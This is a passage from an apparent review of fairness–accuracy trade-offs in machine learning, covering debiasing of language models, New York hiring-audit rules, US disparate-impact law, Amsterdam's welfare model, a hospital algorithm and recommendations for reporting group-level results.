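Both scores range from −100% to 100%, with 0 as the ideal. The second formula ties bias to accuracy because a model that correctly answers "unknown" to ambiguous questions rarely gives a stereotyped answer. But it only counts accuracy on those questions. A model that always answered "unknown" would be 100% accurate on them and 0% accurate on the clear ones, and it would never give a stereotyped answer. A model that picked among the three choices at random would score about 0 on both formulas.

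Yang and colleagues found that prompts against bias pushed models in the first direction.

| Model and prompt | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | "Unknown" on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 3.00% | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 0.15% | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral-7B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.72% | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
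| GPT-3.5, original | 0.46% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 0.03% | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

With the added phrase, Mistral's bias score almost vanished, but the model stopped answering most questions that had an answer. Even when it named someone on a clear question, it was right only about 75% of the time, down from 89%. To check whether the "unknown" option explained all of the lost accuracy, Yang and colleagues removed it. Without it, Mistral's accuracy on clear questions was 87.8% with the original prompt and 66.4% with the phrase, so the phrase also made the model worse at choosing between the two people.

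The low bias score for the original Mistral was also misleading. On ambiguous questions, the model gave the stereotyped answer 38.2% of the time and the opposite answer 26.0% of the time, a difference of 12 points. The reported score is only 3% because the formula uses the bias measured on the clear questions, where most of the model's answers followed the facts.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on clear questions and raised it on ambiguous ones in all three models in the main experiment. If the two kinds count equally, average accuracy rose slightly for each model, for example from 56.6% to 61.2% for Mistral and from 83.9% to 84.7% for GPT-3.5. A user who mostly asks clear questions would still get less accurate answers.

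### Compressed models

Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. This can make the model less capable, which might make it look less biased. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (February 2026), Hua, Lotfi and Chen compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 bias datasets and found no general shift towards more or less bias. The stereotype scores on StereoSet changed negligibly, whereas they should have drifted towards 50 if quantisation had mainly made the models guess.

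Individual answers changed much more than the overall scores did. On one dataset, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score, because the switches roughly cancelled out. Models were most likely to change answers they had been unsure about, and storing parameters in 4 bits caused more changes than storing them in 8. The effects differed between social groups: bias rose by up to 18.6% for some and fell by up to 14.1% for others.

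These bias results cannot show whether a particular improvement came with lost ability without a separate ability test of the same quantised model. The difficulty is greater because Hua and colleagues used only the ambiguous half of BBQ, where a model that had stopped answering questions would get a perfect score.

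## Deployed systems and audit rules

Some laws also require comparisons between groups but not evidence that the tool works. New York City requires employers to publish how often their hiring software selects people of each sex and race, but not whether it picks good employees. Under federal discrimination law, a tool's usefulness matters, but only after someone has shown a disparity. Evidence on both the accuracy and fairness of deployed systems is rare, but exists for a welfare model in Amsterdam and an algorithm at a large American hospital.

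### What a New York bias audit measures

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Either rate then gives an impact ratio:

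impact ratio = group's rate / rate of the group with the highest rate

The employer must publish the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the source of the data. None of the required calculations uses a true label, such as how well someone later did the job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

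The city's own example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Scoring rates range from 37.5% for white applicants to 64.2% for Hispanic applicants, so the lowest impact ratio by race is 0.58. The example includes no evidence that the score predicts anything. Random scores would show racial differences at least this large about a third of the time, so these could easily be due to chance.

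A tool that scored applicants at random would be useless, but it would put about half of each group above the median. Whether its published audit looked fair would depend largely on the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each of seven groups, the lowest impact ratio would typically be about 0.92, which would look reassuring. With groups as small as those in the culture-fit example, at least one ratio would usually be below 0.8.

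The scoring rate can also miss real disparities, because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but one group's scores are spread 25% more widely. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer sets its interview cutoff two standard deviations above the average, using the narrower group's standard deviation, it selects 5.5% of the wider group and 2.3% of the narrower group, a ratio of 0.42.

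### What the published audits show

Employers care about the number 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. For example, an employer that gives the tool's score less weight than some other criterion may fall outside the rules. Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish, because a federal discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year.

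In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and 96% of those were above 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where groups are often small.

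The results are less certain because some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

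A few audits published results close to those of a random tool. The rules allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, and others used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such results do not measure how the tool treats real applicants. One audit based entirely on test data had a dashboard that marked every result green.

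*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they wrote. Neither they nor the other researchers report an employer that narrowed a gap by switching to a less accurate tool, but the published audits could not have revealed such a case.

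### When a fairer alternative counts in US law

Federal law treats a disparity as the start of an inquiry. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe how this works for practices that have a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantage a group without openly using group membership. The main statutes cover employment, housing and credit, and cases under them broadly follow three steps:

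1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparate impact.

The third step rules out most ways of closing a gap by making a model worse. A lender could reject an alternative that used coin flips to reach a selection ratio of 0.80, because that model would be much worse at identifying good borrowers. But if the lender already used such a model, a plaintiff might fail at the first step, and the court would not consider whether the model worked.

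New York's rules take their calculations from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Those guidelines also expect an employer that justifies a test to study its validity and make a reasonable search for alternatives with less adverse impact. The city kept only the first step, the ratio, and did not require a validity study or a search for alternatives.

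Courts and agencies disagree about how well an alternative must perform. Some require it to be "equally effective", while others accept one that is comparably effective or costs somewhat more. Black and colleagues adopt the strictest standard, requiring the alternative to match the original, within a small margin, on the measure the original was trained to optimise. They argue that such alternatives almost always exist, because models with the same accuracy can make their mistakes on different people. They therefore want the law to require companies to search for one before deploying a model. They acknowledge that the search may yield only a small improvement, especially if the original model makes few errors.

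The safeguard can fail, depending on how performance is measured. In the Bank dataset, always answering "no" is two points more accurate than the useful marketing model described earlier, and it has no selection gap. If performance is measured by accuracy alone, it would count as a less discriminatory alternative. Companies can also define performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. Black and colleagues would require companies to justify their definition in court.

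A dispute over the lender Upstart shows why the permitted margin matters. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its underwriting model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features, along with different training settings. Several of the resulting models had smaller disparities and performed within the range of uncertainty around the original's performance. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed on how to decide whether two models perform equally well.

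Federal enforcement has weakened since Black and colleagues published their paper. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact liability. The order left the statutes in place. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, which did not include gender, nationality or age.

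The city gave journalists the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing data on individuals, so it ran their tests on its own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. These are the figures for the original model, with the last two rows calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
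| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59% | 58% |

The model was only modestly better than guessing, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%. About 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating, so flagging all of them would have been slightly more accurate than using the model.

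The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. A model that flagged nobody would satisfy this exactly. Flagging people by coin flip would produce unequal rates if base rates differed, because a group with a larger share of real negatives would have a larger share of its members wrongly flagged.

The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications not worth investigating. This almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags.

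Other gaps grew. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed more than before in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents and non-parents differed more in their false positive rates. Lighthouse Reports calls the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which overstates the theory. Chouldechova's formula shows that an imperfect model cannot close all these gaps at once when base rates differ, but narrowing one does not always widen another.

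The results still looked good enough for a live trial. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register now lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

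In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, but the reweighted one wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

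Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 18 more women than men, a difference that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size.

The poor performance probably had more to do with the threshold than with the reweighting. More than half of the training records were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports think the threshold was therefore too low for real applicants. Raising it would have reduced the number of people flagged, but they do not think the low threshold explains why the bias reversed.

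In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.

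Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Smart Check shows that a model can pass a fairness test on past cases and then be neither fair nor useful on new ones, but it is not evidence that reducing a measured gap made a model less accurate.

### A hospital algorithm that could improve on both

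The hospital case is more encouraging. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test of whether an organisation could make an algorithm fairer without reducing its accuracy. They applied it to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3%.

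The data covered 43,202 White patients and 5,582 Black patients. Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year, since the programme was meant for people with the greatest needs. They measured unfairness by the difference between the two groups' averages. If enrolled Black patients are sicker than enrolled White patients, Black patients probably had to be sicker for the algorithm to select them.

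The test starts from the assumption that no available algorithm is better than the hospital's for Black patients, better for White patients and fairer, all at once. It then looks for evidence against this:

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a rival algorithm that enrols the same share of patients.
3. Use the second half to check whether the rival is significantly better on all three measures. One failure is enough to reject it.
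4. Repeat with new random splits (seven in this case), and take the median p-value. For the usual 5% significance level, it must be below 0.025.

Taking the median makes it harder for an analyst to keep trying new splits and report only a lucky one.

The table gives averages over the seven splits, with a random forest as the rival.

| | Hospital's algorithm | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
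| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, so the hospital could have improved fairness while also improving accuracy for both groups. When Auerbach and colleagues tested how large an improvement the data would support, they found that the hospital could have cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

Levelling down would fail this test. If the hospital gave out places by lottery, enrolled patients would be no sicker than the average patient, so accuracy would fall for both groups, even if the gap between them narrowed. The test resembles the no-harm criterion in NH-Fair but is stricter, because both groups must do significantly better.

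The result depends on what the hospital was trying to achieve. Its algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, while the rival predicted their illnesses, and the test measured accuracy by how well each predicted illness. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost instead, they could not establish that any improvement was possible. A hospital that could justify predicting cost as its goal might therefore still defend the original algorithm. But failing to find an improvement would not prove that none exists, since the data may be too limited or the method of finding a rival too weak.

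The test could support a case under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The agency that provides the money enforces the law, so after the 2025 executive order such a case is less likely than one in employment, where individuals can sue.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Auerbach and colleagues could run their test because the hospital's records showed how ill every patient later became, whether enrolled or not. Most deployed systems lack this information. An employer sees how well the people it hires do the job, but not how the people it rejected would have done. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

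Suppose an employer hires 40 of 100 applicants, and 30 of them do well. Precision is 75%, but the true positive rate and accuracy depend on how the 60 rejected applicants would have done. If none of them would have done well, the true positive rate is 100% and accuracy is 90%. If all of them would have, the true positive rate is 33% and accuracy is 30%. The employer cannot check equal opportunity or equalized odds between groups without making assumptions about the people it rejected.

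Amsterdam's records had a similar weakness. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged, but for most of the others the "true" label was a caseworker's judgement that no investigation was needed. If caseworkers missed more problems in one group than in another, the measured error rates would be wrong for both the model and the caseworkers.

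## How to report accuracy and fairness together

Researchers who test bias mitigation methods on benchmark data have a label for every person in the data, so they can report much more than most employers and lenders can. Many still report only one accuracy figure and one or two gaps between groups, which isn't enough to tell a fairer model from one that is just less accurate.

### What papers report now

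The survey by Hort and colleagues covers 324 papers with experiments. These papers used an average of 2.7 datasets, and 45% used only one fairness measure. Only 143 stated how many times they had repeated the experiment. Of the 308 that compared their method with anything else, 254 compared it with the original model, 13 with a random baseline and four with a constant classifier.

The survey recommends using at least three datasets, two fairness measures and one performance measure, and repeating each experiment 10 times. The list does not include a random baseline, so a method that works mostly by guessing could meet this standard.

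That survey ends in July 2022. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at both ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, which specialises in fairness, and more than half of the relevant papers at each conference used it.

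Reviews of medical research found similar habits. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that 72.4% of the classification papers at a 2023 medical imaging conference reported accuracy and 8.9% reported balanced accuracy. More than half of the conference's papers gave no estimate of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that only 11 of the 78 studies it reviewed compared results between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points, so some of the other 67 may have missed similar gaps.

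Some published models may not beat guessing. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), which covers software that recognises emotions, found seven studies with at least one result whose uncertainty range included the chance level.

### Seven things to report

| What to report | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Each group's size, true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy, before and after mitigation | A gap that closed because the better-served group lost |
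| 2. A constant classifier, a coin-flip classifier and partly randomised versions of the original model, on the same plot as the method | A method that loses more accuracy than guessing would |
| 3. Results compared at the same gap or the same accuracy, with the whole Pareto frontier | A winner that depends on which settings the researchers chose |
| 4. Worst-group accuracy, and any group that lost | Harm hidden by an average |
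| 5. A performance measure with a known value at chance | High accuracy that comes from repeating the common label |
| 6. Intervals over training runs and resampled test data | A lucky run or a lucky test set |
| 7. Results on test data with the real proportions of groups and labels | A gap that shrank because the test set changed |

A full table of group rates matters because researchers can summarise the same results in different ways, and the table lets readers calculate whichever summary they prefer. If four groups have true positive rates of 80%, 80%, 80% and 60%, the highest and lowest rates differ by 20 points, but the average distance from the mean is only 7.5 points. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) asks researchers to state which summary they used and why, and to give the number of people with each combination of group and label.

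Han and colleagues also show why the whole frontier matters. They compared four methods of removing bias from a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Each method has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so the researchers had to choose one version of each to compare. They tried seven rules for choosing, and each method came first under at least one.

One of the rules was to take the fairest version of a model. For Iterative Nullspace Projection, which repeatedly removes group information from the model's representation of a text, this version was at most about 44% accurate, judging from the published figures, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. When methods start from different base models, unprocessing can make them comparable.

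For the fourth item, Gupta and colleagues define two checks. "Not worse off" requires that no group lose accuracy, much like NH-Fair's no-harm criterion. "No lost benefits" requires that every group get at least as many positive labels as before. A classifier that approves everyone always passes the second check, so that check can't replace the first. Gupta and colleagues also took the extra parameters from their fairness method and tuned them for accuracy alone. This showed whether an improvement came from the fairness goal or from having a more flexible model.

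The last item matters because balancing a test set can shrink the selection gap, as it did on Adult. In the two-group example, if half of each group were real positives, the original model's selection rate in group 2 would rise from 25% to 35%, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to 15. Researchers can still vary the training data, as *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) does, while keeping the test set fixed so that differences in the results come from the models.

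### A specimen results table

Suppose two teams try to improve the original model from the two-group example. Each group has 1,000 people, with 500 real positives in group 1 and 300 in group 2. Their methods, A and B, both reduce the equal-opportunity gap from 20 points to 8.

The table also includes three baselines. The first changes a random 15% of group 1's positive labels to negative and leaves group 2's labels unchanged. The second replaces 60% of all labels with fair coin flips. The third labels everyone negative. The first two have the same 8-point gap as the two methods. Where a cell has two figures, group 1's comes first.

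| | Original | Method A | Method B | Refusals in group 1 | Coin for 60% | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 80.5 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy by group (%) | 80.0, 81.0 | 80.0, 81.1 | 77.0, 79.7 | 75.5, 81.0 | 62.0, 62.4 | 50.0, 70.0 |
| True positive rate (%) | 80, 60 | 80, 72 | 66, 58 | 68, 60 | 62, 54 | 0, 0 |
| False positive rate (%) | 20, 10 | 20, 15 | 12, 11 | 17, 10 | 38, 34 | 0, 0 |
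| Balanced accuracy by group (%) | 80.0, 75.0 | 80.0, 78.5 | 77.0, 73.5 | 75.5, 75.0 | 62.0, 60.0 | 50.0, 50.0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap (points) | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Selection gap (points) | 25 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 10 | 0 |

A paper on method B could truthfully report that the method cut the equal-opportunity gap by 60% and lost only about two points of accuracy. It could add that method B has a smaller selection gap and a smaller gap in false positive rates than method A. A reader with only those figures might think that method B gives up a little accuracy for more fairness.

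The group rates show otherwise. Method A finds 36 more of the real positives in group 2 but also produces 35 more false positives there, and it changes nothing for group 1. Method B finds fewer real positives in both groups. It also produces more false positives in group 2, so the group that needed help gets more errors of both kinds. Method B's gap closed because group 1's true positive rate fell by 14 points while group 2's fell by two.

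The baselines show how much Method B improves on simpler methods, which the group rates do not. Method B is 16 points more accurate than the coin-flip baseline with the same gap, so it would pass a test like Fairea's. But it is only 0.1 points more accurate than randomly rejecting 15% of the people in group 1 whom the original model had selected, which gives almost the same result without training a new model.

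A measure with a known value at chance helps when mistakes have unequal costs. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or criminal justice. One alternative is net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / number of people

Here w is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. Labelling everyone negative always scores zero. The score for labelling everyone positive depends only on the base rate and w, so readers can calculate it in advance.

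Suppose the example concerns medical screening, and the benefit of finding a real case is four times the harm of a false alarm, so w is 0.25. The original model scores 0.269 and method A scores 0.282. Method B scores 0.235, less than the 0.250 from labelling everyone positive. A clinic with these priorities would do better to send every patient for further tests than to use method B, even though method B is 78% accurate.

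### How much results vary between runs

Training the same model twice can produce different fairness gaps. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on census records 50 times, with the same data and settings. The average odds difference, a fairness measure, varied widely between runs, while the F1 score varied much less. Similar accuracy across runs therefore doesn't show that fairness is stable.

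Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training records. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed that order and changed only the network's starting weights, the variation dropped sharply. The records seen most recently strongly affected predictions, especially for under-represented groups. By choosing the order, the researchers could change the gap within one pass through the data while barely affecting overall accuracy.

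This makes it easy to report a lucky result. Suppose a method has no effect on the gap, which averages 10 points with a standard deviation of two points between runs. A researcher who trains the model 10 times and keeps the run with the smallest gap will report a gap of about seven points on average. Reporting the average and spread over all the runs prevents this.

Training a large model many times takes a lot of computing power. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much the fairness gap changes between successive passes through the training data in a single run, which they found to be a good substitute for many separate runs. But they used the same test set throughout, so their figures leave out the uncertainty from testing only a sample of the people the model might be used on.

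Bootstrap resampling measures that uncertainty. The tester draws a new sample with replacement from the test set, recalculates the results, and repeats this thousands of times. To compare two models, the tester should evaluate both on the same sample each time and record the difference between their results. This paired comparison is usually more precise because both models are tested on the same easy and hard cases.

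In the specimen, suppose method A finds 48 real positives in group 2 that the original model missed, and misses 12 that the original found. The true positive rate rises by 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 17. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from different people would widen the interval to about 4 to 20. The remaining 8-point gap between the groups has an interval of about 2 to 14 points, so we can't tell precisely how much unfairness is left.

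*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports both kinds of variation. The researchers trained their models with five random seeds, resampled 1,000 test documents 10,000 times, and counted how many seeds gave an interval for the change in the selection gap that included zero. For one legal article, all five intervals included zero when the researchers identified ethnicity by keywords, but only three did when they used software that recognises names. The keywords found 136 documents in the protected group, and the software found 59. Readers would not have seen this disagreement if the paper had reported only one seed and one definition of the group.

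An error bar is only useful if readers know what it covers. The checklist in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) includes items on the source of variation, such as the data split or the starting weights, and on whether the bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error. With 25 runs, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation, so confusing them makes a result look far more or less certain than it is.

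Results also vary between datasets. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, trained 5,440 models on 44 tabular datasets, using seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression. Many changes from the ordinary model were no larger than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no method consistently ranked first. Learning Fair Representations generally ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model, in some cases because its labels had collapsed. Researchers should report such failures, because leaving them out makes a method look more reliable than it is.

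### Combined scores

Researchers often want a single number to rank models. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, introduced one to fairness research called distance to the optimum. It treats accuracy and the gap as coordinates on a graph and measures how far a model is from an ideal point. If the ideal is perfect accuracy with no gap, then

distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + gap²]

A lower distance is better. A model that is more accurate than another and has a smaller gap always has the lower distance. When each model is better on one measure, the formula weights a point of accuracy and a point of gap equally, which may not match what users care about.

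Guessing can improve this score. Replacing a small share of a model's labels with guesses lowers the distance whenever

gap² > (1 − accuracy) × (accuracy − accuracy of the guess)

The right-hand side is small when one label is common. In the Bank dataset, a constant classifier that always answers "no" is 87.3% accurate. For a model that is 90% accurate, some guessing improves the score if the gap is larger than about five points. If the gap is 10 points, the model's distance is 0.141 and the constant classifier's is 0.127, so ranking by distance would put the useless classifier first.

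Something similar can happen with real models, such as MCDP, the penalty method with near-perfect fairness scores on skin lesions. If we use the area under the curve that Tan and colleagues report in place of accuracy, and their demographic parity score in place of the gap, MCDP's distance is 0.170 and the ordinary model's is 0.219, even though MCDP is worse at ranking lesions.

The score also depends on the choice of ideal point. *Balancing out Bias* sets it at the best accuracy and the smallest gap among the models compared. On the biography data, a model with 74.7% accuracy and a 7.4-point gap scored 0.092, almost the same as the ordinary model, which scored 0.093 with 82.3% accuracy and a 16-point gap. Adding a useless classifier that gives everyone the same profession would move the ideal gap to zero and change the two scores to 0.118 and 0.160. Because lower scores are better, the less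 accurate model would then be clearly ahead.

*Balancing the Scales* (2024) measures distance from two different ideal points. It uses distance from perfect accuracy and fairness to decide when to stop training, and distance from the best results achieved to choose the other settings. Distances are therefore comparable only when researchers state the ideal point and use the same one throughout.

Other combined scores either multiply accuracy by one minus the gap or divide the gap by a measure of performance. StereoSet's icat score is a variant of the first kind. The table shows several scores for the specimen results, calculated with the equal-opportunity gap. TPR and FPR are the overall true and false positive rates.

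| Score | Better if | Original | Method A | Method B | Refusals in group 1 | Coin for 60% | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to perfect accuracy and no gap | Lower | 0.279 | 0.210 | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.386 | 0.400 |
| Accuracy × (1 − gap) | Higher | 0.644 | 0.741 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| (TPR − FPR) × (1 − gap) | Higher | 0.467 | 0.551 | 0.475 | 0.479 | 0.215 | 0 |
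| Gap / (TPR − FPR) | Lower | 0.343 | 0.134 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.343 | Undefined |
| Distance to the best balanced accuracy in each group | Lower | 0.035 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.258 | 0.414 |

Method A ranks first on every score. But method B ranks above the original model on the first four scores, even though both groups have lower balanced accuracy under method B. Random refusals in group 1 also rank above the original model on those four scores.

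Using TPR − FPR instead of accuracy solves only part of the problem. This difference is zero for any guess, so a constant classifier gets the lowest possible product. Replacing labels with guesses across the whole population also lowers the product, as long as the gap is below 50 points. But a developer can still raise the product by making predictions worse for only the better-served group.

The last score avoids this by leaving out the gap. Tan and colleagues use a similar distance to choose their ordinary model. They treat each group's accuracy as a coordinate and measure the distance from the best accuracy observed for each group. The version in the table uses balanced accuracy instead, because group 2's plain accuracy hardly changes under method A. With either version, harming a group can never improve the score. But a model with a large gap can still score well if no other model in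 the comparison does better for the worse-served group.

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under a method's whole trade-off curve, which avoids having to choose one model to represent the method. But any method can extend its curve by guessing more and more often, so some of the area comes from models that nobody would use. Their partial version counts only the part of the curve above a minimum accuracy. Setting that minimum above the accuracy of the best constant classifier would remove the least useful part.

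A combined score can help a developer narrow down hundreds of models, but the developer still needs the group rates to judge the ones that remain.

### Objections to worst-group measures

Developers can improve some worst-group measures, such as the lowest true positive rate, just by labelling more people positive. Worst-group accuracy is harder to manipulate, but it can still be done. If the worst-served group has a base rate of 80% and the model is 75% accurate for it, labelling everyone in that group positive raises the group's accuracy to 80%. Worst-group balanced accuracy prevents both kinds of manipulation, because a model that labels everyone in a group positive always has a balanced accuracy of 50% for that group.

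Plain worst-group accuracy can also stay the same when a model improves. In the specimen, group 1 has the lower accuracy and group 2 has the lower true positive rate. Method A finds many more of group 2's real positives, but worst-group accuracy stays at 80% because group 1's results don't change. Worst-group balanced accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5%.

A second objection is that these measures don't account for inequality between groups. If balanced accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in one group and from 75% to 76% in the other, the worse-served group gains 1 point, but the gap grows from 5 points to 14. As with levelling down, how much the gap matters depends partly on whether the groups are competing for the same places. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues recommend raw scores when the main concern is how well each group does, and gaps or ratios when the main concern is how the groups compare.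 Reporting both lets readers apply their own standard.

Small groups are the hardest problem. If group 2 had only 30 real positives, a true positive rate of 72% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 310 real positives. Even if a method has no real effect, chance will make roughly half the groups look slightly worse off.

Leaving small groups out of the table would hide any harm to them. It is better to report their results with the group size and interval, and to say when the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers can also decide before the test how large a loss would count as harm. If they choose five points and a group's interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 10, the study has not ruled out harm to that group.

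More labels would narrow the intervals, but labelling can take a lot of expert time. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, note that an expert takes between 2 and 15 minutes to label one medical image. Their method uses a small labelled sample to estimate the missing labels in a much larger set of records, separately for each group. In two audits of medical data, this roughly halved the variance of the estimates, about the same improvement as doubling the number of labels, which makes intervals about 29% narrower. The labelled records must be a random sample of the whole set and include enough records from each group.
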